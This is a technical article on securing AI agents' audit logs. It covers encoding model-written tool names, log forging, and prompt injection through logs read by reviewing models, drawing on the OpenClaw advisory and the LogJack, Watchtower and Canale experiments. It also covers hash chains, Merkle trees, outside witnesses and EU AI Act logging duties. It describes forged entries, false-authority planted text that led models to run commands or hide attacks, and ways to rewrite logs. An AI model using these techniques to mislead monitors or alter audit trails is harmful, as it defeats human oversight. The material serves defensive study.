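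Truncating a string before encoding it also limits the size of the result. In ASCII-only JSON, one character becomes at most 12, as an emoji does, so 200 characters become at most 2,400. Developers can then choose a truncation limit that keeps the whole record within their logging system's maximum length.

Truncation isn't reversible, because two long names may share their first 200 characters. The length shows how much is missing, and the hash shows whether two full names were the same. To recover the missing text, the investigator would need the raw output that the harness saved separately.

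### Encode where the record is written

The harness should encode a string when writing it to the log, because a log, a database and a web page each need a different encoding. If it encoded every string as soon as the model produced it, it would send the encoded body to the mail server, and Bob would receive an email full of `\n` in place of line breaks. MITRE adds that the writer and the reader must agree on the file's character encoding, since otherwise the reader may find special characters that the writer did not detect. ASCII-only output reduces this risk because most common encodings represent ASCII characters the same way.

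Encoding strings in one place also avoids encoding them twice. A second pass would turn `\n` into `\\n`, so an investigator who decoded the text once would see a backslash and an n where the model had written a line break.

In a comment on SEI's rule, developer Adam Walczak points out that libraries also write to the log, sometimes before the application has checked the data. For example, the JSON parser in Alice's harness might log part of a malformed tool call. A logger that encodes everything it writes protects these messages too. David Svoboda, who helped to maintain the rule, came to agree that a logger that lets data create a false message is "faulty by design". He added that the application must still check whether a user name is acceptable, because the logger can't. The application must also check tool names for the same reason.

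The Python guide to MITRE's CWE-117 has a filter for Django, a web framework, that encodes the message before the logger writes it. However, Python's logger keeps a message such as "unknown tool: %s" separate from the name that will replace `%s`. The filter encodes only the message, so a line break in the name still gets into the log. Developers should encode the text after Python has combined the message and the name, in the component called the formatter.

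### Does structured logging make this unnecessary?

A structured log provides all the protection needed for values stored in their own fields, as long as the serialiser works correctly, because the serialiser encodes each value as it writes the record. `write_record` does only this, and the Python guide to MITRE's CWE-117 recommends structured logging ahead of every other method.

The protection is incomplete if the harness builds a sentence first and puts it in a single field:

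```python
json.dumps({"message": f"{session} {user} unknown tool: {name}"})
```

The serialiser keeps this on one line, so the model still can't add a record. But it receives the whole sentence as one value, so it can't separate the harness's words from the model's. If the model requests a tool called `find_notes, approved by alice`, the message will read "s-17 alice unknown tool: find_notes, approved by alice", and a reader can't tell whether the harness or the model wrote the part about the approval. A stronger encoding of the sentence would not help, because the name contains no special characters. The harness has to keep the name in a separate field.

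Logging parsed arguments can cause problems even when they have their own field. According to the Python documentation, the `json` module accepts and outputs `NaN` ("not a number"), which isn't valid JSON. If the harness parses the model's arguments and logs the resulting object, a model that writes `NaN` can produce a record that stricter software rejects. The module also keeps only the last value when a key is repeated, so the log would omit any earlier values for that key. Logging the model's original argument text as one string solves both problems.

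The module's `indent` setting can also easily break a structured log. It makes JSON more readable by spreading it over several lines, but a program that expects one record per line can no longer read it.

### Testing the encoding

Developers can test both properties with random strings. Completely random characters are a poor choice because Unicode has about 1.1 million possible code points and only ten of them end a line in Python. A random string of 20 characters would include one about once in 5,600 attempts. It is better to choose from a short list of troublesome characters:

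```python
import json
import random

CHARS = ["a", "n", " ", "\\", '"', "'", "\n", "\r", "\v", "\x00",
         "\x1b", "\x7f", "\x85", "\x9b", "\u2028", "\u202e",
         "\u0430", "\ud83d"]

for _ in range(100_000):
    name = "".join(random.choices(CHARS, k=random.randint(0, 20)))
    line = json.dumps({"unknown_name": name})
    assert len(line.splitlines()) == 1
    assert line.isascii() and line.isprintable()
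    assert json.loads(line)["unknown_name"] == name
```

The first two checks look for characters that could end a line or affect the display. The last check decodes the record and compares the result with the original. If decoding always returns the original, two different names can't produce the same output. The list contains only one half of a surrogate pair. If a developer adds the other half, `\ude00`, the last check will soon fail because of the JSON flaw described above.

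These checks cover only the encoder, so developers should also send hostile names through the real harness and compare the number of log writes with the number of records the usual log reader finds. The test should include calls with malformed arguments, refused calls and calls that return errors.

Static analysis examines code without running it. The CodeQL documentation describes a check that looks for paths by which user input can reach a log entry unsanitised. It rates the check's precision as medium, so developers should expect some false alarms. OpenSSF lists a similar CodeQL check for Python but none in Bandit, another popular tool. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against log forging, although it claims only that it can find some cases.

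Developers who check an agent's code with a static analysis tool such as CodeQL need to make sure the tool treats the model's response as untrusted. CodeQL's description refers to "user input", and its example is a command-line argument, so a check may ignore text from a model's API until somebody marks it as a source. Code that passes the check may still encode strings badly. CodeQL's own corrected example deletes only two characters, so the line separator U+2028 can still reach the log, and the original name can't be recovered.

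## What can an encoded string still do to whoever reads the log?

Encoding protects the structure of the log file, but people and programs often decode the strings when they read the log. A language model reading the log can also follow an instruction in plain English, which most encodings leave unchanged.

### Programs that undo the encoding

Suppose Alice's company collects the logs of all its machines in one place using a log shipper, a program that forwards log entries to another system. The shipper reads the harness's JSON record of the forged tool name from s-17 and parses it, which turns `\n` back into a real line break. If the shipper then writes the values to a plain-text file without encoding them again, the false email to the press appears on its own line.

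| Where the name is | What it looks like | Does it forge an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness's JSON log | `find_notes\n09:22:31 INFO ...` | No |
| Shipper's memory | `find_notes`, a real line break, the false entry | No, it is still one value |
| Central plain-text log | Two lines | Yes, the line break is active again |
| Search system that stores each line as a record | Two records | Yes, and the false one is now valid JSON |

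After the last step, only the harness's original log shows that the false entry was once part of a tool name. This would not have happened if the shipper had forwarded the JSON unchanged.

A person can undo the encoding with a single option. Many engineers search JSON logs with `jq`, a command-line program that normally prints strings in encoded form. The `-r` option prints the raw value, which is easier to read, but any line breaks and terminal control sequences in it become active again.

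Web dashboards are sensitive to different characters. HTML, the language of web pages, uses `<`, `>` and `&` as structure, but ASCII-only JSON normally leaves them unescaped because they have no special meaning in JSON. If a tool name contains HTML tags and the dashboard inserts it into the page unescaped, the browser treats the tags as part of the page. A refused call could then appear with a false "approved" label, or a script could run with the rights of the administrator reading the log. Most web frameworks escape such text by default, so developers mainly need to avoid turning that off.

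Auditors often want the log as a spreadsheet. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula, and some do the same for a plus, a minus or an @ sign. Quotation marks in the exported file don't prevent this, because the program removes them before it interprets the cell. A formula can display something different from the text in the log, or build a link that sends the contents of other cells to an outside address. The exporter can put an apostrophe in front of such values, though only in the exported copy, because it changes the value. Alternatively, the auditor can import the column as text.

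*Gateway logging*, a manual page for the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes one file of JSON records that feeds both a terminal command and a tab on a web page. The software masks passwords and other secrets separately for each output, and encoding needs to be done separately for each output too.

Removing dangerous characters once, when the model's request arrives, can backfire, as one developer explains in *Sanitize command strings before logging them* (2015), a discussion among developers of the Bitcoin Core software. If the program filtered its input, `getblock` with a hidden control character would become another way to write `getblock`. If Alice's harness did this, a request for `send_email` with a hidden character would match the real tool, and the harness would send an email when it should have refused the call.

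### An instruction needs no special characters

Companies use language models to debug software from its logs, sort security alerts and review other agents' actions. Suppose Alice's company has a second model read each day's audit trail and report suspicious calls. An attacker could get the office assistant to request a tool whose name is an English sentence to the effect that the security team has already cleared the session.

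The harness refuses the call and logs the name correctly. ASCII-only JSON leaves the sentence unchanged because the sentence contains only letters, spaces and a full stop. The Linux audit system's hexadecimal format would disguise it, but the reviewing model needs the decoded text to judge the call. The record is accurate and well-formed but may still mislead that model.

### The OpenClaw advisory

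Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the security company found a weakness of this kind. Its staff had installed OpenClaw on a spare computer and asked the agent to help with configuration problems. The agent diagnosed the problems by reading its own logs, and the staff noticed that those logs contained text from outside clients.

When a WebSocket connection to OpenClaw's gateway closed before the client had finished connecting, the gateway logged several request headers. These included User-Agent, in which a client program identifies itself, and Origin, which normally gives the website that opened the connection. An attacker's client can put almost any text in either header, and the gateway accepted nearly 14,800 characters without requiring a login. An attacker could therefore leave text in the log and wait for the user to ask the agent to debug something, since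 the agent might then read the log. Eye Security cites search data showing more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet.

The researchers who found the problem tested this with text that imitated the end of one log record and the start of another. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's guardrails detected the attempt and kept the agent from acting on it. Eye Security's longer account makes the slightly weaker claim that the team could not "reliably" make the agent follow the text, and adds that the test triggered no outside connections or actions.

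GitHub's advisory *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (17 February 2026) rates the flaw as low severity and says its impact is limited if no model or other automation reads the logs. OpenClaw's *Gateway*, the code change that fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, replaces control characters and invisible formatting characters with spaces and cuts each header value at 300 characters. That limit rules out long fake records but still leaves room for several English sentences. The advisory also recommends treating logs as untrusted input and not letting an agent automatically carry out instructions it finds in them.

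### Experiments on models that read logs

The OpenClaw test covered one agent and one style of attack. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 hostile texts and 10 harmless ones in real cloud resources such as application logs, error reports and build output. Each hostile text contained a command, often presented as the fix for an error. Some commands would have given an account more rights, and others would have downloaded and run a program.

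Eight models could read these resources and request commands, which the test harness intercepted without running. Shah tested each model on each hostile text five times, for 160 trials in total, and counted an attack as successful if the first dangerous command the model requested was exactly the planted one. In the main condition, the instructions allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. In another condition, they also said that it must not carry out any fixes.

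| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, fixes forbidden | Any dangerous command, fixes allowed | Dangerous command on harmless text, fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
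| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The planted text probably did affect Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the model looks immune in the first column. It requested dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the hostile trials and never on harmless text. Claude Opus 4.6 requested dangerous commands about as often on harmless text as on hostile text, so the attack explains less of its behaviour. Shah identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns, which makes the last two columns less certain. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so their rates may not hold for current models.

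Hostile texts worked better when they looked like company procedures. In five trials each, GPT-4o always resisted one obvious attack but always obeyed a text that cited a made-up procedure number. Commercial filters for prompt injection did badly for a similar reason. Microsoft's caught 1 of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts without the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results, though Shah's abstract lists it among those that largely failed.

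A model that reads the log can do damage without running commands. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini synthetic security logs and asked it to label events, summarise them or recommend a response. False claims of authority got 68% of attacks labelled as harmless when the model had no defences, but direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never did. Summaries were even easier to corrupt. When text in the log imitated the end of the log and a final verdict, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or called it harmless.

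An attacker who can see the model's verdict can also revise the string and try again. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company where a model reads security alerts and may close them. Fixed, instruction-like strings led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close alerts for one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model write the planted text, see the verdict and try again.

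Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. The adaptive attacker got 22% of the other 27 closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without planted text. The attacker got 17% of the rest closed at the first attempt and no more in the next three. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugger. Telling a model to treat log fields as data gives little protection here, because the model can treat a false claim as data and still believe it.

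### Limiting and labelling the text

None of these experiments varied the length of the planted text, so there is little evidence for length limits. A limit does prevent elaborate fake records, but one of the false claims of authority that Pandey and Bhujang used in their tests needs only about 50 characters. A limit has little downside if the harness keeps the full text elsewhere.

There is better evidence for separating the fields the harness wrote from those a model or an outsider wrote. Pandey and Bhujang put each field between named tags and told the model the contents were untrusted. They also tried adding a keyword filter to the tags, or restricting the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

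| Defence | False authority, labelling | Imitated log structure, summaries | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Tags | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Tags and keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look stronger than they are, because they include two kinds of attack that rarely or never worked even without a defence. Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers had the best average but did worse than tags alone against false authority. A model misled by a false claim will still pick the wrong answer from the list. These results come from one small model and artificial logs.

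Tags add almost no overhead, so they are worth using despite these results. The harness should also escape any tags inside the values, since the text could otherwise appear to close its own field. Pandey and Bhujang recommend this escaping but did not test it separately.

A company can go further and withhold the model-written text from the reviewer. The second model at Alice's company would then receive only the user, the tool's name from the harness's list, the policy decision, the outcome and the size of the data. It could still detect forty emails in one minute or ten refused file reads, but not that an email contained the payroll, so a person or another check would have to look at the content.

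Research on agents that repair computer systems offers some support for removing untrusted text. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that mislead such agents through manipulated telemetry. The attack needed no prior knowledge of the target and got past some defences against prompt injection, according to CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), the notes to an interview with Pasquini. The team's defence uses the structure of the telemetry to sanitise it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. The result may not carry over to an audit trail, where the model-written arguments are often the evidence.

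### Giving the reading model no power to act

In Shah's experiment, an instruction forbidding fixes cut the success rate to below 2% for seven of the eight models, but Llama 3.3 still requested the planted command in 30% of trials. The instruction only added text to the model's input, and all the tools were still available. If the harness offers no tool that runs commands, the model can't run one, whatever it reads. Shah recommends this, along with human approval for changes, but did not test either. A fault that occurs overnight would then go unfixed until somebody wakes up.

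A model without tools can still write a false summary, as gpt-4o-mini did. Closing an alert is also an action, because it can stop a person from seeing the evidence. When Canale let models close alerts freely, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks.

Canale's complete system limits the model with a fixed policy. Ordinary software calculates a risk score for each alert, and any alert scoring 0.9 or above goes to a person without reaching the model. The model may close other alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated environments, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new environments, it hid four attacks.

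Much of that improvement came from better detection before the model, which often produced several alerts for one attack. Canale credits the policy's limits with keeping four attacks from being missed, but they also added 2.5 false alarms a day. The confidence rule is also weak for models that always report high confidence. A small model that Canale trained reported 0.9 every time, so the rule never stopped it from closing an alert.

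Alice's company could use a simpler policy and have a person check every email to an outside address, even if the reviewing model finds nothing wrong with it. The person would see many harmless emails, but a planted sentence could not change which ones they see.

### Checking findings against the original records

The reviewing model should cite a `record_id` for each finding, and a program should then look up that record in the harness's own log, which takes little compute. Suppose the model reports that Alice's assistant emailed the press, but the cited record is a refused call with no `send_email` in its `tool` field. The program would reject the finding. It should not use the central plain-text copy for the lookup, because the shipper may have turned the false entry into a separate line there.

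This check catches invented events, but the model can cite real records and still draw the wrong conclusion. In Canale's tests, every event the models cited was in the evidence, yet they closed many real attacks.

The check can't find what the model left out either. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models as investigators of computer intrusions. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that could be established from the logs, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. An investigator who accepted only properly cited findings would have missed the other three quarters.

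Finding omissions requires a search that doesn't depend on the model. A program can list every refused call and every email to an outside address, and a person can read a random sample of the records the model left out. Reading the sample takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save. A small sample will miss most records, so riskier calls should make up a much larger share of it.

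## How can later changes to the log be detected?

Looking up a finding in the harness's own log is useful only if nobody has altered the log since it was written. The company can make the log difficult to alter by choosing where to store it, and can link the records with hashes so that any changes are detectable.

### Storage that only accepts additions

Suppose Alice's company gives the harness an account on a separate log server, and the server lets that account add records but not change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the assistant and finds the harness's password can then add false records but can't remove true ones.

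This separation is weaker on a single machine. A Linux administrator can mark a file as append-only, but anyone who gains administrator rights can remove the mark. Many cloud storage services offer stronger protection called object lock, which blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file until a set date.

Sharif's draft recommends keeping two copies of the log, a searchable database for daily use and an append-only copy. Someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, should run the append-only copy and compare the two hourly or daily. An investigator can also use the second copy to restore a changed record, which is impossible with a hash alone.

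Append-only storage doesn't stop whoever runs it from changing the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator also controls the append-only log, readers still have to trust the operator. A client in a dispute with Alice's company, for example, has little reason to trust the company's administrators.

### The hash chain

SHA-256, the hash function in most of these designs, turns any text into a fingerprint of 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the harness calculates each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

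```text
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1) followed by record(n) )
```

Here is the chain for the first three records of session s-17. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `r-0041` | `read_file`, allowed | `0000` | `5e1c` |
| `r-0042` | `read_file`, completed | `5e1c` | `91ab` |
| `r-0043` | `send_email` to bob@example.com, allowed | `91ab` | `d407` |

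Suppose somebody wants to hide that the assistant read the minutes, and changes "completed" to "failed" in `r-0042`. A program that verifies the chain recalculates each hash and finds the change:

```text
r-0041   own hash: stored 5e1c, recalculated 5e1c         matches
r-0042   own hash: stored 91ab, recalculated 3f62         FAILS
```

The forger can replace the stored hash with `3f62`, but the next record still contains the old value:

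```text
r-0042   own hash: stored 3f62, recalculated 3f62         matches
r-0043   previous hash: stored 91ab, should be 3f62       FAILS
```

Deleting `r-0042` also breaks the chain, because `r-0043` would then follow a record whose hash is `5e1c`.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls on a separate machine, keeps a chain of this kind. Its verifier reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash or a record that doesn't match its own hash. Sharif lists crashes during writing and damaged storage as possible causes of a break, so a break doesn't prove that there was an attack.

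### One record, one sequence of bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and JSON allows many ways to write the same record. These two lines contain the same data but have different hashes:

```text
{"seq": 2, "duration_ms": 12}
{"duration_ms":12.0,"seq":2}
```

If a log shipper reorders the fields or removes the spaces, every check fails even though the recorded facts are the same. Programming languages also format numbers differently. Python keeps `12.0` as it is, while JavaScript writes `12`.

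*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman as RFC 8785, defines one fixed form of JSON for hashing. The form has no spaces between values, sorted field names, and only one way to write each number and string. The verifier parses a record, rewrites it in this form, and calculates the hash. Sharif's draft requires this scheme and forbids any other.

The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which matters for text from a model because these values are exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion. A program that follows the scheme could write 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so somebody could replace one with the other without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing longer numbers as strings.

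The scheme also requires a program to stop with an error if a string contains half of a surrogate pair, so a model could keep a call out of the chain by putting half a pair in the tool's name.

The harness can avoid both problems by hashing the exact bytes of each line it writes. This is simpler than RFC 8785, but it works only if somebody keeps the original file, because a copy that another program has rewritten will fail the check. It seems the better choice for an audit trail, which should have a protected original anyway.

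### Two changes that a chain misses

The forger who changed `r-0042` can also correct the previous hash in `r-0043`, recalculate that record's own hash, and do the same for every later record. The resulting chain is valid because calculating the hashes requires no secret. Sharif estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so rewriting a million records would take under two minutes.

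The forger can also delete the newest records. Without `r-0043`, the first two records still form a valid chain. The forger is especially likely to do this because the newest records describe the attack.

Sharif's draft recommends ending each session with a closing record that includes the number of records and a combined hash. A missing closing record may mean that someone removed the end of the log, but a crash can also leave it missing. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also remove records from the end and write a new closing record.

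The draft starts a new chain for each session, so deleting all of session s-17's records wouldn't break any other session's chain. aiAuthZ avoids this weakness by putting all its records in one chain.

The other weakness is in how the draft erases personal data. The harness replaces the record with a "tombstone", which includes the original record's hash so that verifiers will accept the break in the chain. Anyone who can edit the file could use a tombstone to erase an embarrassing record. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers only a hash of the sensitive content, so the company can erase the content without breaking the chain. The system also adds a record of the erasure.

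Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite because a forger needs the private key to sign the altered records. But if the harness holds the key, an attacker who controls the harness can sign anything. Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal whether the newest records are missing. Signatures are optional in Sharif's draft and add one to two milliseconds per record.

### Keys that the harness destroys

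An attacker who takes over the harness can use only the keys that are still there. The harness can therefore use a new key for each record and destroy the old one:

```text
tag(n)   = keyed hash of record(n), made with key(n)
key(n+1) = SHA-256( key(n) ), after which the harness erases key(n)
```

A keyed hash is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can calculate. It is easy to calculate the next key from the current one, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the previous key.

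Suppose an attacker takes over the harness at 09:22, when it is about to write its 50th record. The attacker finds `key(50)` and can calculate every later key, but not the ones the harness used at 09:14, so they can't produce a matching tag if they change the recipient of Bob's email. An auditor who has kept `key(1)` in a safe can calculate all the keys and find the change.

Cryptographers developed this idea in the 1990s. Bellare and Yee (2001, first version 1998), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, treat audit logs as one of its uses. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that takes little computation and also encrypts the log. With this method, an attacker who captures the machine can't read the entries it wrote before the capture, or change or destroy them without being detected.

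The method doesn't stop the attacker from writing false records from 09:22 onwards. They can also delete everything after the 40th record. They can't continue the log from there without `key(41)`, but the auditor may mistake the sudden end for a crash. The method also requires that no old keys remain in backups or snapshots of the machine.

This method also doesn't protect a client from Alice's company, which created `key(1)` and could rewrite the entire log if it kept a copy.

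### A witness outside the company

The latest hash in a chain depends on every earlier record, so those 32 bytes commit the company to the whole log up to that point. Suppose the harness sends the latest hash and the number of records to an outside auditor every hour. If somebody rewrites `r-0042` next week, the new chain won't contain the hash that the auditor received. If they delete records from the end that the auditor has already counted, the log will be shorter than the auditor's count. The auditor needs to see the records only if there is a dispute.

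aiAuthZ provides its latest hash for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that if someone with full rights rewrites the whole table, only an outside copy of the hash can reveal it.

Records written since the last deposit remain unprotected, so hourly deposits leave up to an hour of the log exposed. More frequent deposits shorten that time but add more overhead. A timestamping authority can serve as the witness by signing a hash together with the current time under the RFC 3161 standard. Sharif estimates that each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. One timestamp for every 100 records would reduce the average to between 0.5 and 2 milliseconds per record.

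A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the harness might have written the record long after the event. The harness can also set an earliest time for later records by adding each timestamp to the log as its own record. The hashes after it depend on the timestamp, so nobody could have calculated them before the authority issued it. Every record must then have been written between two times that the company doesn't control.

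### Proving one record among a million

To check one record in a simple chain, a client has to recalculate every hash from that record up to the one deposited with the auditor, which may require thousands of records about other people's emails.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The harness hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For the four records of Alice's request, with `H` for the hash function, this gives:

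```text
H1 = H( r-0041 )    H2 = H( r-0042 )    H3 = H( r-0043 )    H4 = H( r-0044 )
H12 = H( H1 followed by H2 )            H34 = H( H3 followed by H4 )
root = H( H12 followed by H34 )
```

The auditor receives only the root. To prove that `r-0042` is in the log without revealing the other records, the company gives the client that record, `H1` and `H34`. The client calculates `H2` from the record, then `H12`, then the root, and compares the result with the auditor's copy.

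Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of a million records takes 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needed about 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

The root changes as the log grows. A second kind of short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses both kinds of proof. According to *Right to History*, Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates.

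*NovaFabric* (2026) applies the same techniques to agents. It signs the record of each run, adds an RFC 3161 timestamp, and puts the record in a Merkle tree. These methods have been in use for years, and the paper does not present them as new.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside witness, and measures what each part adds. The prototype writes every tool call in CBOR, a binary format with a fixed form for hashing, and adds it to the hash chain. All records go through a single writer, because two calls that finished together might otherwise both be linked to the same previous record.

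After every 100 records, the program builds a Merkle tree and hashes its root together with the result for the previous batch. It then publishes the resulting 32-byte hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The sensitive content stays in separate storage, encrypted with a different key for each record, so a company can reveal three records out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

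The main test used 10,000 artificial events and 30 runs. Each row in this table adds one part to the row above.

| Set-up | Median time per record | 99th percentile | Bytes per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Fixed fields, written in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Blockchain deposits | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

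The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The paper describes the totals as what the system "adds". Both times are tiny next to the 12 milliseconds that Alice's file read took. The long delays occur at every hundredth record, when the program completes a batch. They don't include the time the blockchain takes to respond. A replay of 38 events from a real coding agent showed the same pattern with shorter times.

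Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 records in four ways, each at ten positions. This table gives the share of changes their program detected.

| Change | Plain JSON | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
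| Write a second, consistent version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain's 90% detection rate depends on which positions were tested. The chain missed only changes to the last record, which was one of the ten positions, because no later record contains its hash. Merkle trees detect changes to that record only if the forger doesn't also alter the stored trees.

The last row matters most because it shows a forger who recalculates everything. The chain and the trees never detected this forger without an outside witness. The result follows from the design and would be the same with any honest witness.

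The prototype's trees have a small flaw. If a batch has too few records to fill the tree, the program repeats the last record, so a log that contains that record twice can have the same root. The sequence numbers should reveal the copy.

Sharif's draft and the prototype make different choices:

| | Sharif | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | JSON under RFC 8785 | CBOR |
| Reach of the chain | One session | All batches from one recorder |
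| To prove one record | Later records up to a deposited hash | Seven hashes and the previous batch's result |
| Outside witness | Recommended | Built in, every 100 records |

Sharif's format is easier to adopt because people can read it and most logging software already handles JSON. However, a harness can follow the draft's mandatory rules without sending a hash to anyone, and its log would then have no protection against a complete rewrite.

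### Is a blockchain worth it?

A blockchain helps most when two organisations are in a dispute and never agreed on a witness. Suppose the assistant at Alice's company hands a task to a supplier's agent, something goes wrong, and each company blames the other and won't accept a hash from the other's auditor. With a public blockchain, anyone who has the record and its proof can check the record, even if the company that wrote it has gone out of business.

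Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 deposits on a test network and estimated prices from that. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would need 100 deposits a day, which would cost about 23 cents on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum or about $689 on Ethereum itself.

They also argue that, of the set-ups they evaluated, only the blockchain allowed a neutral check without an agreed intermediary. This argument is weak because they didn't test a timestamping authority or any other outside witness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, which proposes a blockchain, concedes that timestamping services and transparency logs may offer similar benefits if readers trust whoever runs them.

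Even with a blockchain, the company and the client must agree before any dispute on which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder. Otherwise, the company could keep two logs under two accounts and later show the more convenient one. The client also needs the records themselves, which the blockchain doesn't store.

For most companies, a timestamping authority or an outside auditor is probably enough, and using both would guard against one of them being careless or dishonest. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have agreed on an auditor.

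### A valid chain can contain a false record

If an honest witness holds the latest hash in the chain, an auditor can use it to check whether the records have changed since the witness received it. This check cannot establish that the records were true or complete when the harness wrote them.

Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that a chain can't rule out omissions. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, and its operator leaves the third out of the log. The log, its signatures and the hash held by the witness are identical in both cases, so checking these records alone can't establish that somebody approved every email.

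*Hearsay* (Zhao, 2026) reports a test with five harnesses and fourteen tasks in which the researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

Careful reading was only a partial substitute. When the researchers gave the logs to language models and a panel of people, even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. The outside log came from the sandbox, the closed environment in which the harness ran, and recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined, which were already in use, only the harness wrote to the log.

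Special hardware might make it harder to omit records. Some processors have a protected area that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway there, so that a client could check that it was the published version, not one modified to skip records. They haven't built this, and it would not reveal an email that bypassed the gateway.

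## What must be logged by law, and what should not be kept?

A hash chain only protects records that someone has made. European law will soon require such records for some agents, but data protection law limits what a company may keep about the people whose names, addresses and letters pass through an agent.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system professionally. Three of its articles deal with logs.

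| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The full text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires logs to record events that help identify when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

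For all other systems, the Act doesn't specify what data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls or users, and it doesn't require tamper-evident logs. The provider of a hiring agent could log each rejection without the tool calls that led to it and claim to comply. That claim would look weak if a missing call had caused harm, since the logs are supposed to help identify risks.

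The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial law requires.

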